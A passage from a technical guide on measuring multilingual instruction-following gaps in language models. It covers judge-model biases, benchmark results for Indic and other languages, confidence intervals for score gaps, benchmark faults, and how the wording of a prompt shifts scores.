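After training, Latxa did better than GPT-5.2 on RECON but worse on FLASK than it had before training, so a team should validate a judge on the kind of responses it will grade. The Spanish and Basque figures for FLASK are less certain because Zubiaga and colleagues took grades that people had given the English responses and applied them to machine translations, which may have been worse than the originals.

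English grading instructions are a sensible default for languages in which the judge is weak. They are less suitable when a criterion, such as the level of politeness in Japanese, has no exact English equivalent. A tester can try the instructions in English and in the language being tested on a few hundred human-labelled responses, then keep the version that agrees more often with the human labels.

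### Longer responses and length-controlled win rates

Judge models tend to prefer longer responses even when they are no better. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, warns that such biases are likely to be stronger in languages the judge knows less well. Zubiaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which comparing responses amplified this preference more than grading them directly. Training that makes a model wordier can therefore raise its win rate without improving its answers, and the effect may differ between languages.

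Length-controlled win rates, used in a version of the English benchmark AlpacaEval, try to remove this effect. A simple way to calculate one is to model the chance that the judge prefers the tested model's response as

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bd)}}$$

Here $d$ is how much longer the model's response is than its rival's, $b$ is the strength of the judge's preference for length, and $a$ is the model's advantage at equal length. The tester estimates $a$ and $b$ from the verdicts, then sets $d$ to 0. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5 for every 100 extra words. The model then has a 67% chance of winning when its response is 100 words longer, but 55% when the lengths are equal.

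In a multilingual test, $b$ needs a separate estimate for each language. The estimate is reliable only if the model's response is sometimes the shorter one. If the model's response is always about 100 words longer, there is no way to tell whether the judge prefers longer responses or prefers that model's responses. The correction can also remove deserved wins, because some answers are longer for a good reason. It's best to publish the raw win rate and the average lengths beside the corrected figure.

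### Checks to run before trusting a judge

Native speakers should label a sample of responses in every language to check the judge. Of the 33 papers in the survey, 23 compared their judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only where it was easiest. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it against people only in English. The procedure for auditing a checker also works for a judge, and shows how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses in each language. These rates matter more than overall agreement because a judge that is too lenient in Hindi can agree with people as often as one that is too strict. If nobody can label responses in a language, it is safer to report only the constraints that programs can check.

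A second judge from another model family should grade the same responses. Nearly half of the surveyed papers (15 of 33) used only one family. Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge barely altered the ranking of models, but the ranking of languages could still change. OpenTrain, a website that summarises research papers, describes a test in which six judges assessed coding agents in five languages. GPT-4o gave the highest share of favourable verdicts in English, and Gemini gave the highest in Arabic and Hindi. Choosing between such judges could change the size of a language gap or even reverse it. If two judges disagree about a gap, human labels are needed to resolve the disagreement.

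For win rates, the judge should compare each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. Yin did this, so a judge with no preference for either position would have picked the first response about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it 54.3% of the time in English and 56.9% in Chinese. A common remedy is to count a win only if the same response wins in both orders and call everything else a tie.

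Evaluators also need to report the share of pairs that end this way for each language, because these ties pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose a model gives the better answer in 70% of comparisons in both English and Swahili, and the order of the answers decides the verdict for a random 10% of pairs in English and 30% in Swahili. Its win rate will be 68% in English and 64% in Swahili, a gap of 4 points that comes entirely from the judge.

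## Comparing scores between languages

A difference between a model's scores in two languages may reflect chance, a misleading average or a fault in the test rather than a weakness in the model.

### Gaps on IndicIFEval

The 321 parallel prompts in *IndicIFEval* allow a direct comparison between English and 14 Indic languages. The table gives loose prompt-level accuracy for eight of the 22 models. Of the 14 languages, Hindi has the highest average score and Sanskrit the lowest.

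| Model | English | Hindi | Sanskrit | Average of 14 | English minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 90.0% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 80.4% | 88.9% | 6.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 85.0% | 64.8% | 76.1% | 12.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2% | 78.5% | 64.8% | 72.8% | 14.4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.4% | 77.3% | 51.7% | 72.4% | 17.0 points |
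| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 79.4% | 67.3% | 72.0% | 19.6 points |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3% | 70.4% | 29.9% | 38.8% | 38.5 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 70.4% | 53.6% | 21.2% | 24.4% | 46.0 points |
| Average of all 22 | 82.1% | 65.4% | 47.1% | 54.7% | 27.4 points |

All 22 models did best in English, but their English scores are a poor guide to which model to use in India. Llama 3.3 70B beat Gemma 3 27B by 3.4 points in English but trailed it by 4.1 points across the Indic languages. The paper's text reports a gap between English and Hindi of about 3 points for these two models together, but that is right only for Gemma (3.2 points). Llama's gap is 12.2 points, so the average is 7.7.

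The team also sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into five groups. Models did well on format constraints, such as bullet points and JSON. Hindi had the smallest gap of any Indic language on format, length and response language. The largest losses were on Sanskrit prompts that required an English answer. The group labelled "keyword" also includes titles, postscripts, commas and quotation marks, so a large gap there may have little to do with keywords.

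Qwen3 models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 5–8 points and narrowed the gap with English at nearly every model size. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whose gap only fell from 36 to 35 points. Part of the narrowing may be because the larger Qwen3 models already score 85–88% in English, so they have less room to improve there. The team did not test reasoning in other model families.

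### An earlier picture from Marco-Bench-MIF

Zeng and colleagues tested an older set of models in 30 languages. Each language's score appears to be an average of the strict and loose scores at both the prompt and instruction levels, so these averages can't be compared directly with the scores above.

| Model | English | French | Russian | Ukrainian | Urdu | Swahili | Kazakh | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
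| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3% | 87.3% | 80.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 74.8% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 83.0% | 72.2% | 54.7% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 64.2% | 37.5% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 74.3% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 56.2% | 39.8% | 32.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7% | 68.8% | 60.6% | 56.2% | 43.4% | 32.9% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
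| Average of all 25 | 76.2% | 71.8% | 63.6% | 58.5% | 53.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% |

According to the paper's text, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores only 50–60% in Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh. But in the detailed results, it scores 80.2% in Nepali and 75.6% in Kazakh. Only its Yoruba score, 62.3%, is close to that range.

Both benchmarks include Bengali, Nepali and Urdu, which gives a rough check on whether a gap measured with one translation also appears with another. Each figure is the English score minus the score in that language, in points.

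| Model | Language | Gap on IndicIFEval | Gap on Marco-Bench-MIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bengali | 14.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nepali | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Urdu | 15.3 | 16.8 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Bengali | 34.6 | 24.4 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Nepali | 39.6 | 32.8 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Urdu | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 36.7 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nepali | 36.1 | 49.3 |
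| Llama 3.1 8B | Urdu | 32.4 | 49.3 |

The two tests give broadly similar results for the first two models, even though they calculate scores differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results differ on which language is hardest. Urdu has the smallest of the model's three gaps on IndicIFEval but ties for the largest on Marco-Bench-MIF.

### What is known about newer models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published scores by language on either benchmark for models released since the middle of the year. The closest results are in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), for which NVIDIA and the Indian research lab AI4Bharat repaired *IndicIFEval*'s checkers and tested ten open models. On strict prompt-level accuracy, averaged over languages, Muse Glimmer 30B scored 85.3%, Gemma 4 31B 85.0%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super, a much larger model, 61.1%. For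 the leading Gemma and Muse models and for Nemotron 3.5 Super, the best and worst languages were 8.5 to 11.6 points apart. The paper gives no English score on this test, so readers can't calculate the gap with English.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how newer models behave. In it, nine models played 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In one game, a player describes a word without using certain related words. The score is the share of games finished without a rule violation multiplied by the quality of play in those games, so it combines compliance with skill. GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 in English and averaged 88.8 over all 30 languages. It scored higher in eight languages, including Finnish and Maltese, than in English. GLM-5.2, the highest-scoring open model, scored 65.6 in English but 40.5 in Irish.

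Gaps are larger on *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in English and ten other languages. When a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the average gap was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for Qwen 3.6 35B. So strong models have not closed the gap everywhere, but these tasks require much more than following a format.

### Whether a gap could be chance

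A different sample of prompts would give a slightly different score. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 72% on 321 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 4.9 points, so its score on all prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 77%.

The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is a corrected version that never extends below 0% or above 100%. For GPT-5's English score of 95.0%, it runs from about 92% to 97%. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, includes a Wilson interval for each of its 48 models in every language. Neither *IndicIFEval* nor Marco-Bench-MIF includes anything similar in its main results.

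Checking whether two languages' margins overlap is a poor way to test a gap on parallel prompts. A prompt that is hard in English tends to be hard in Hindi too, so the two scores rise and fall together when the sample changes. A paired comparison takes account of this by looking at each prompt in both languages. Here is an invented result for 321 prompts:

| | Passed in Hindi | Failed in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
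| Passed in English | 217 | 45 |
| Failed in English | 15 | 44 |

The model scores 81.6% in English and 72.3% in Hindi. Only the 60 prompts with different results in the two languages affect the gap. If $b$ prompts pass only in English and $c$ only in Hindi, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{margin}=\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 45 and 15, the gap is 9.3 points and the margin of error is 4.6, so the true gap is probably between 5 and 14 points. Treating the scores as coming from unrelated sets of prompts would have given a margin of 6.5.

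Readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish $b$ and $c$. GPT-5's scores on *IndicIFEval* correspond to about 305 passes in English and 298 in Hindi, a gap of 2.2 points. If the model passed seven prompts only in English and none only in Hindi, the margin of error would be 1.6 points. If those counts were 15 and 8, the margin would be 2.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

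With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer than the formula. It gives the probability that tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. This is 1.6% for a split of seven to none and 21% for 15 to eight.

To compare English with the average of the 14 Indic languages, a tester can take the English result for each prompt (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and subtract the share of the 14 languages in which the model passed. The mean of these differences is the gap, and its margin of error is 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{321}$. This method works prompt by prompt because the 14 Indic scores come from the same 321 prompts, so they aren't 4,494 independent results. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) could use a simpler method that combines each language's error as if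 it were independent, because its grammar test has different sentences in each of its 101 languages.

A large table will also contain some gaps that look real only by chance. Comparing 22 models' scores in English with their scores in 14 other languages gives 308 gaps. Even if none were real, about 15 would exceed their 95% margins of error. These margins also leave out errors in the checkers and the effect of each prompt's wording.

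### How averages mislead

The easiest mistake is to compare averages from different prompts. Dussolle and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 scored 86.7% on the English IFEval and 92.7% on their Spanish test. The 6-point difference is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but it doesn't show that o1 follows instructions better in Spanish. The Spanish test may be easier, since 100 of its 115 prompts have a single constraint, compared with half of IFEval's.

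The same problem can arise within one benchmark. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) tests a Tamil model on all of *IndicIFEval*'s Tamil prompts, 430 based on native texts and 489 translated. The published comparison between languages uses only 321 of the translated prompts, so Agaram's scores aren't directly comparable with those in it.

Leaving out languages can reverse a ranking. If a developer tested Llama 3.3 70B only in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, its average would be 77.6%, which looks better than Gemma 3 27B's 76.1% over all 14 languages. But Gemma scores 81.2% on those three languages. A less obvious case is in the dialogue games, where Hakimov and colleagues left out Wordle in Chinese because the game needs five-letter words. The Chinese average therefore covers 13 games, while the others cover 14. If Wordle is harder than the other games, leaving it out raises the Chinese score.

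A single language can also change how two models rank on a leaderboard. Qwen3 32B leads Llama 4 Scout by 0.4 points on the average of 14 Indic languages. Without Sanskrit, in which Scout scores only 51.7%, Scout leads by 0.6 points. Neither lead is large enough to mean much.

Giving every language equal weight in the average makes Sanskrit, which has very few native speakers, count as much as Hindi. Pooling all the prompts gives more weight to languages with more prompts. *IndicIFEval* has 457 prompts based on native texts in Hindi and 257 in Assamese, and the reason for that difference doesn't matter to users. A company choosing a model should weight each language by its expected number of users, then separately check the language with the lowest score.

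English scores close to the maximum also hide differences between languages. Gemini 3 Flash fails only about 12 of the 321 English prompts, some of which may be faulty. A harder set of constraints might show a much larger advantage in English. With the current set, later models can hardly improve in English, so the gap between their scores in English and other languages will tend to shrink as they improve in the other languages.

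Finally, there are several ways to express a gap, and they can disagree about which model is worst:

| Model | English | Indic average | Difference | Share of English score kept | Failures, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% | 6.1 points | 94% | 2.2 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 72.0% | 19.6 points | 79% | 3.3 times |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 70.4% | 24.4% | 46.0 points | 35% | 2.6 times |
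| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2% | 18.3% | 35.9 points | 34% | 1.8 times |

Aya has the largest difference in scores between languages, Llama 3.2 1B keeps the smallest share of its English score, and Llama 3.3 70B has the largest relative increase in failures. Llama 3.2 1B looks the most consistent across languages of the four by that last measure, because it fails so often in English.

Hakimov and colleagues report each model's score in other languages as a share of its English score. In their weakest official EU languages, GLM-5.2 keeps 61.7% of its English score and Apertus, a small open model, keeps 10.7%. Measured in points, GLM-5.2 has the larger gap (25.1 against 19.1), because Apertus scores only 21.4 in English.

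A gap can also narrow because English scores fall. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares models finetuned on multilingual examples with the same models finetuned on a more English-heavy mix. The multilingual version of one 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 points higher on Marco-Bench-MIF but 7.6 points lower on the English IFEval. A reader who saw only the gap would mistake this for a success. Publishing both scores beside every gap prevents that mistake.

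### Training data

Different explanations for a language gap predict low scores from different models. If the test is faulty in one language, nearly every model should score low in that language. If the cause is too little training text in that language, models trained on more of it should do better.

Aya Expanse is a good test case because Cohere designed it for 23 named languages, and Marco-Bench-MIF includes 21 of these and nine others. Based on Zeng and colleagues' figures, the 32-billion-parameter version averages 70.1% in the 21 languages and 45.5% in the nine. GPT-4o also finds the nine somewhat harder, averaging 76.5% compared with 81.5% in the 21, but that difficulty accounts for only about 5 points of Aya's 25-point gap. Cohere's training data probably explains most of the rest.

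Chen and Jumelet found a similar pattern for grammar. They tested whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a version with one wrong word form, so guessing would score 50%. Before finetuning, the largest models in each of six families averaged 97.9% accuracy in the languages with the most web text and 65.3% in those with the least. This is a correlation, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can follow an instruction such as a word limit. Still, a model that can't reliably form correct sentences in a language will struggle to satisfy constraints in it.

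The amount of public web text in a language does not fully explain how well models score in it. For all seven open models in the dialogue games, the weakest official EU language was Irish or Maltese. But GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese, slightly above its English score, although English has far more text on the web. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that near-equal performance is possible, but not from public web text alone. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether licensed text, machine-translated text or later training explains GPT-5.4's Maltese score.

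The evidence that models do best in their developer's language is mixed. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, both from Chinese companies, scored higher in Chinese than in any of the other 29 languages. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also did best in Chinese, though narrowly, while China's DeepSeek V4 Pro did best in German. The Chinese test lacked the Wordle game, which could have raised the Chinese scores of all four models. *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic puzzles, separately supports the idea, since GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English on one task and about as well on the others.

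### Model size

Larger models in the same family usually have smaller gaps on *IndicIFEval*:

| Family | Parameters | English | Indic average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 65.1% | 26.1% | 39.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 81.9% | 60.1% | 21.8 points |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 86.0% | 73.6% | 12.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 88.2% | 76.1% | 12.1 points |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 65.4% | 25.8% | 39.6 points |
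| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 85.0% | 54.3% | 30.7 points |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 87.8% | 71.1% | 16.7 points |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 87.2% | 72.8% | 14.4 points |

Most of the benefit of increasing model size comes by 12 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 barely improves in English beyond 4 billion, so the gap between its English and Indic scores narrows almost entirely because its Indic scores rise.

Size matters less when comparing models from different families. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 70B have almost the same Indic average (60.1% and 60.6%), although the Llama model is more than 17 times as large. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, scores 72.0%. In the dialogue games, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 averaged 40.5, behind Gemma 4 26B at 50.3. Size seems to help a model make use of multilingual training, but it doesn't make up for a lack of that training.

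### Script

Script alone does not explain low scores, though researchers often blame them on non-Latin scripts. The best way to check is to compare languages that share a script. On *IndicIFEval*, the 22 models average 65.4% in Hindi, 56.9% in both Marathi and Nepali, and 47.1% in Sanskrit, although all four languages use Devanagari. Urdu, which is close to Hindi in everyday speech but uses a form of the Arabic script, has the second-highest average of the 14 languages, at 60.3%.

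Zeng and colleagues suggest that right-to-left scripts are a particular problem, and cite a score of 54.7% for Llama 3.3 70B in Urdu. Llama's Urdu score is actually 73.7%. The 54.7% is its score in Ukrainian, which is written left to right. Llama scores 72.2% in Russian, which has nearly the same alphabet as Ukrainian, so the alphabet can't explain the weak Ukrainian result either. Qwen2.5 72B scores 77.8% in Arabic but 51.4% in Hebrew, although both are written right to left and GPT-4o does equally well in them.

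Script may affect scores indirectly through tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a set of results from a translation company, reports that the same dialogue takes about 1.4 times as many tokens in Korean or Arabic as in English. If a tester caps every response at the same number of tokens, the model has room for less text in those languages. A response cut off at the cap may miss a required minimum length or closing phrase. Hakimov and colleagues set a limit of 500 tokens per turn in most of their games. Testers should report how often responses reach the limit in each language, or set it high enough that they almost never do.

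### Faults in the test

The Polish prompts or checkers in Marco-Bench-MIF probably contain errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen-Plus, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B all score 6 to 11 points lower in Polish than in Czech on this benchmark, even though there is more Polish text on the web. In the dialogue games, the average score is 3 points higher in Polish than in Czech. A native Polish speaker could find such errors by reading the failed responses.

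The dialogue games themselves may be flawed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower in Spanish (70.0) than in Irish (76.3), which is hard to explain by training data. GPT-5.4's worst language was Romanian, at 74.1. Language models translated the game files, and native speakers checked the translations in six languages, which didn't include Spanish or Romanian. At least one model completed 86% or more of its games in every language, so the files were usable, but a word list could still have been unusually difficult.

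NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found errors in *IndicIFEval* and made 3,188 repairs to the benchmark, which has about 11,800 prompts. In 2,171 cases the released checkers silently failed to enforce a constraint, which can only raise scores. Other faults included word-boundary failures and a letter counter that replaced Indic letters with random Latin ones. The translated prompts had fewer of these problems than the prompts based on native texts, which is somewhat reassuring about the gaps in the first table. The team didn't retest the models in that table, so it isn't clear how much their scores would change.

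Estimates of the effect of repairing a test vary widely. When the same team cleaned MILU, a multiple-choice test from Indian examinations, three models gained 1.4 to 1.6 points. LILT reports an average gain of 20.7 points on a test of AI agents after people audited and adapted the test's machine translations. LILT sells that kind of work, but its result is plausible because one mistranslated detail can make a long task impossible.

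Some score gaps between languages remain even with better translation. The puzzles in *XLGoBench* come from human-validated templates, and models still did worse in some languages, especially Tamil and Telugu. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a Gemma agent and a Qwen agent both scored lower on Qwen's weaker translations, by similar amounts, so translation quality changed the size of the language gap without favouring either agent.

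The published evidence doesn't establish why models score so low in Sanskrit. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash score much lower in Sanskrit than in any other Indic language, which suggests a fault in the test. But little modern Sanskrit text exists, so every model may lack training data. Having people who read Sanskrit audit GPT-5's responses would show how much of the gap comes from the checkers.

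## Separating the effect of language from the effect of wording

Translating a prompt also rewords it. If a model does worse with the Hindi for "answer using exactly eight words" than with the English, the cause may be Hindi itself or the particular phrase the translator chose. Interpreting a language gap therefore requires knowing how much the score changes when the prompt is reworded in the same language.

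Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that an effect of wording can look like an effect of language. They trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. On a multiple-choice science test, the English model scored 2.3 points higher. A second English model, trained on text translated into Spanish and back, also scored 2.3 points below the first. When they scored each answer using the most probable of several paraphrases under the model, the gaps shrank to 0.3 and 0.1 points. This kind of multiple-choice scoring depends heavily on the exact words of the answers, so the effect could be smaller in instruction following.

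### Ten ways to ask for an exact number of words

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu et al., 2026) measured the effect of wording on instruction following in English. Its test, WISE, has 100 short tasks, such as naming the largest planet, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The versions of each task differ only in how they phrase the length constraint. The model, target, checker and decoding settings (which control how the model picks each word) stay the same. Each model answers every version three times, and the checker counts all the words in the response, including any introduction.

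Thirteen models from seven companies took the test. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose saved answers averaged about three words whatever the target, possibly because the team's software failed to save the full response. These are the averages for the other eleven:

| Wording | Exactly N words | Change from the plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | +0.7 points |
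| Answer using exactly N words. (plain wording) | 49.5% | |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | −2.6 points |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | −8.6 points |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | −10.4 points |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% | −12.2 points |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% | −15.2 points |
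| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | −20.5 points |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% | −23.9 points |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% | −30.5 points |

Among the six wordings the team tried first, the best scored 21.2 points higher than the worst. A second run added four more wordings, which scored 36.9%, 34.0%, 25.2% and 18.7%. The plain wording scored 49.2% in that run, 30.5 points above the worst, so random variation explains very little of the gap.

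Negative phrasing alone doesn't explain the lower scores, since "do not fail to" did as well as the plain wording. In a further test on nine models, the plain wording scored 54.9%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which has no negative but is longer and puts the number at the end, scored 36.7%. A longer positive sentence with the number slightly earlier scored 48.2%. The number's position matters for translation because a translator can't always keep it where English has it.

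Models also differed widely within these averages. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 54.7% to 4.7% but barely affected Claude Opus 4.8 (82.3% to 79.0%). Opus's score fell much more with "Use no word count except N", from 80.7% to 24.0%. That wording also produced many very short answers, such as DeepSeek Chat's "Jupiter" when asked for the largest planet in five words.

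Zhan and colleagues then tried three other constraints on six models, each with a positive, a prohibiting and an avoiding wording. The gap between the best and worst wordings was 33.2 points for using a keyword exactly once and 8.8 points for writing 8 to 12 words, and the avoiding wording did worst on both. For JSON output the gap was 7.6 points and the avoiding wording did best. That reversal is due to one model, GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%. Without it, the avoiding wording averages slightly below the positive one.

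### Model rankings and the human check

Under "Use no word count except N", Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place. Among pairs of models that were not tied under either this wording or the plain one, 24.1% swapped order. Some swaps happen by chance, since 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) swapped between the two runs of the plain wording. Under "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", only 7.4% swapped, so that wording changed the ranking no more than a rerun did.

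To check that the wordings mean the same thing, five people judged whether each one required exactly N words. They judged the plain wording and the five avoiding or excluding wordings from the second run at all four targets, giving 20 judgments per wording. At least 18 of the 20 were "yes" for every wording. All 20 were "yes" for both the plain wording and "no length other than N words", yet models complied with the latter 12.2 points less often.

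A wording can be unnatural even when people agree on what it means. Few users would write "Use no word count except 8", for example, so the widest gaps in WISE probably overstate the variation among ordinary prompts. But "Do not use more or fewer than N words" is ordinary enough, and it still lowered the score by 10 points.

### IFEval++

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 IFEval prompts, three each of three kinds. One of the original prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

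| Kind of variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Only the wording | A "blog-style article" of at least 400 words |
| Distractor | An extra instruction that the checker ignores | Separate the paragraphs with a blank line |
| Reconfiguration | The constraint's setting or the request | Around 450 words |

GPT-5-mini then screened the variants, with the checkers' code in its prompt so it could spot mismatches. In a trial on 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it missed three.

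The measure, reliable@k, is the share of prompts for which the model passes all of $k$ versions. If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when the response to version $j$ of prompt $i$ meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{reliable@}k=\frac{1}{541}\sum_{i=1}^{541}\prod_{j=1}^{k}v_{ij}$$

With $k=1$ this is ordinary prompt-level accuracy. All 46 models scored lower when they had to pass all ten versions. Four of them show the range:

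| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 79.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

The paper gives the drops as relative figures, 18.3% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3 0.6B. In points they are 17.5 and 35.8.

These drops are too large to serve as a baseline for language gaps, because most of the variants change more than the wording, and passing ten prompts is harder than passing one even if all ten are equally difficult. Dong and colleagues also had some models answer each original prompt ten times with random sampling. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten times on 85.6% of prompts and Qwen3 8B on 71.0%. So roughly a third of Llama's drop and more than half of Qwen's could occur even with the wording unchanged.

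A better baseline comes from the share of prompts on which a model passed both the original and one rephrasing. GPT-5 passed both on 93.3% of prompts, so its accuracy on the rephrased prompts alone was at least 93.3%, at most 2.6 points below its accuracy on the originals. For Llama 3.3 70B, the drop was at most 2.5 points. Rewording a varied benchmark changes the overall score much less than rewording a single constraint does, because gains on some prompts offset losses on others.

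By this standard, Llama's 19.6-point gap between English and the Indic languages on *IndicIFEval* is far too large to come from ordinary rewording, but GPT-5's 2.2-point gap between English and Hindi could come from it. The effects of rewording don't offset each other if a translator uses the same awkward phrase in every prompt of one type, because scores for the whole type then move in one direction, as in WISE.

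### Faults in IFEval's own prompts

While building the variants, Dong and colleagues found faults in IFEval itself. They list 49 prompts that they corrected before testing any models:

- 29 prompts demand all capitals or all lowercase without asking for English, although the checker requires English.
- Six contain incompatible constraints, such as repeating a request that has commas in it while using no commas.
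- Five contradict the checker's settings. One asks for the letter "o" at least six times, and the checker wants it fewer than six times.
- Four ask for two responses without stating that they must differ.
- Three demand a response in one language only but require words from another.
- One asks for "at least" five sections where the checker requires exactly five, and one asks for six asterisks but shows seven.

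Translation can make a fault in a prompt affect one language more than another. For example, if a prompt tells the model to repeat a request containing commas and also to use no commas, no English response can do both. A Chinese response can still pass because the checker doesn't detect Chinese commas. Correcting the English prompts before translating them avoids this problem.

### Evidence from other languages

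WISE and IFEval++ tested only English prompts, although a few IFEval prompts ask for answers in another language. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (Liu and Tang, 2026), a study of models that write tunes to given specifications, comes closest to comparing the two effects directly. A prompt might ask for a tune in D minor that is exactly 16 bars long. Because the response is musical notation, the same checkers work for prompts in any language. The table gives the share of prompts for which Qwen3 4B met every constraint, before and after each change to the prompt.

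| Version of the model | New English wording | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 16.3% → 11.3% | 16.0% → 1.3% |
| Trained on one English wording | 90.0% → 77.7% | 80.7% → 55.3% |
| Trained on three English wordings | 81.5% → 79.7% | 74.0% → 58.7% |

Liu and Tang conclude that the main difficulty for models is handling new wordings within a language, but their results suggest that language matters as well. The model trained on three wordings lost only 1.8 points on a new English wording but 15.3 points on a Chinese one. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese prompts included harder combinations of constraints, and the team tried only one Chinese wording. A second Chinese wording would have shown whether the first was unusually difficult.

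Wording also matters within other languages, at least on other kinds of test. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) reports average scores from about 37% to 57% on the same reading test, depending on which of five Finnish prompts was used. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measures whether models go along with an answer that the prompt endorses. On 48 prompts in Twi, a Ghanaian language, Qwen3 8B did so 70.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% with a native paraphrase. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that wording affects scores in other languages as much as it does in English.

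In *IFMTBench*, the average range across seven instruction languages was 5.4 points with one constraint per prompt. Measuring how much of that range comes from the languages rather than the wording would require several wordings in each language.

### Measuring the wording spread in each language

A tester can add a wording baseline to an existing benchmark as follows:

1. **Write native wordings.** For each common constraint type, native speakers write perhaps five phrasings that people would really use. These shouldn't be translations of the English phrasings, which would carry English habits into every language. Use the same number in each language, because the worst of ten wordings will tend to score lower than the worst of five.
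2. **Check the meaning.** Other native speakers state what each wording requires, without seeing the checker's settings. Drop any wording that they read differently.
3. **Change nothing else.** Run every request with every wording, keeping the model, target, checker and decoding settings fixed. Collect several responses to each prompt. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) found that on knowledge questions, responses varied more in the target language, so a single response may be less reliable there.
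4. **Report the mean, the worst and the spread.** If $C_f$ is the score with wording $f$, and there are $k$ wordings, these are

$$C_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f}C_f,\qquad C_{\text{worst}}=\min_f C_f,\qquad \text{spread}=\max_f C_f-\min_f C_f$$

Calculate them separately for each model and constraint type, since WISE shows how much an average can hide.

5. **Compare the language gap with the spread.** The gap is the difference between the two languages' means.

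Here is an invented result for one model, with each language's wordings in order of score:

| | English | Hindi |
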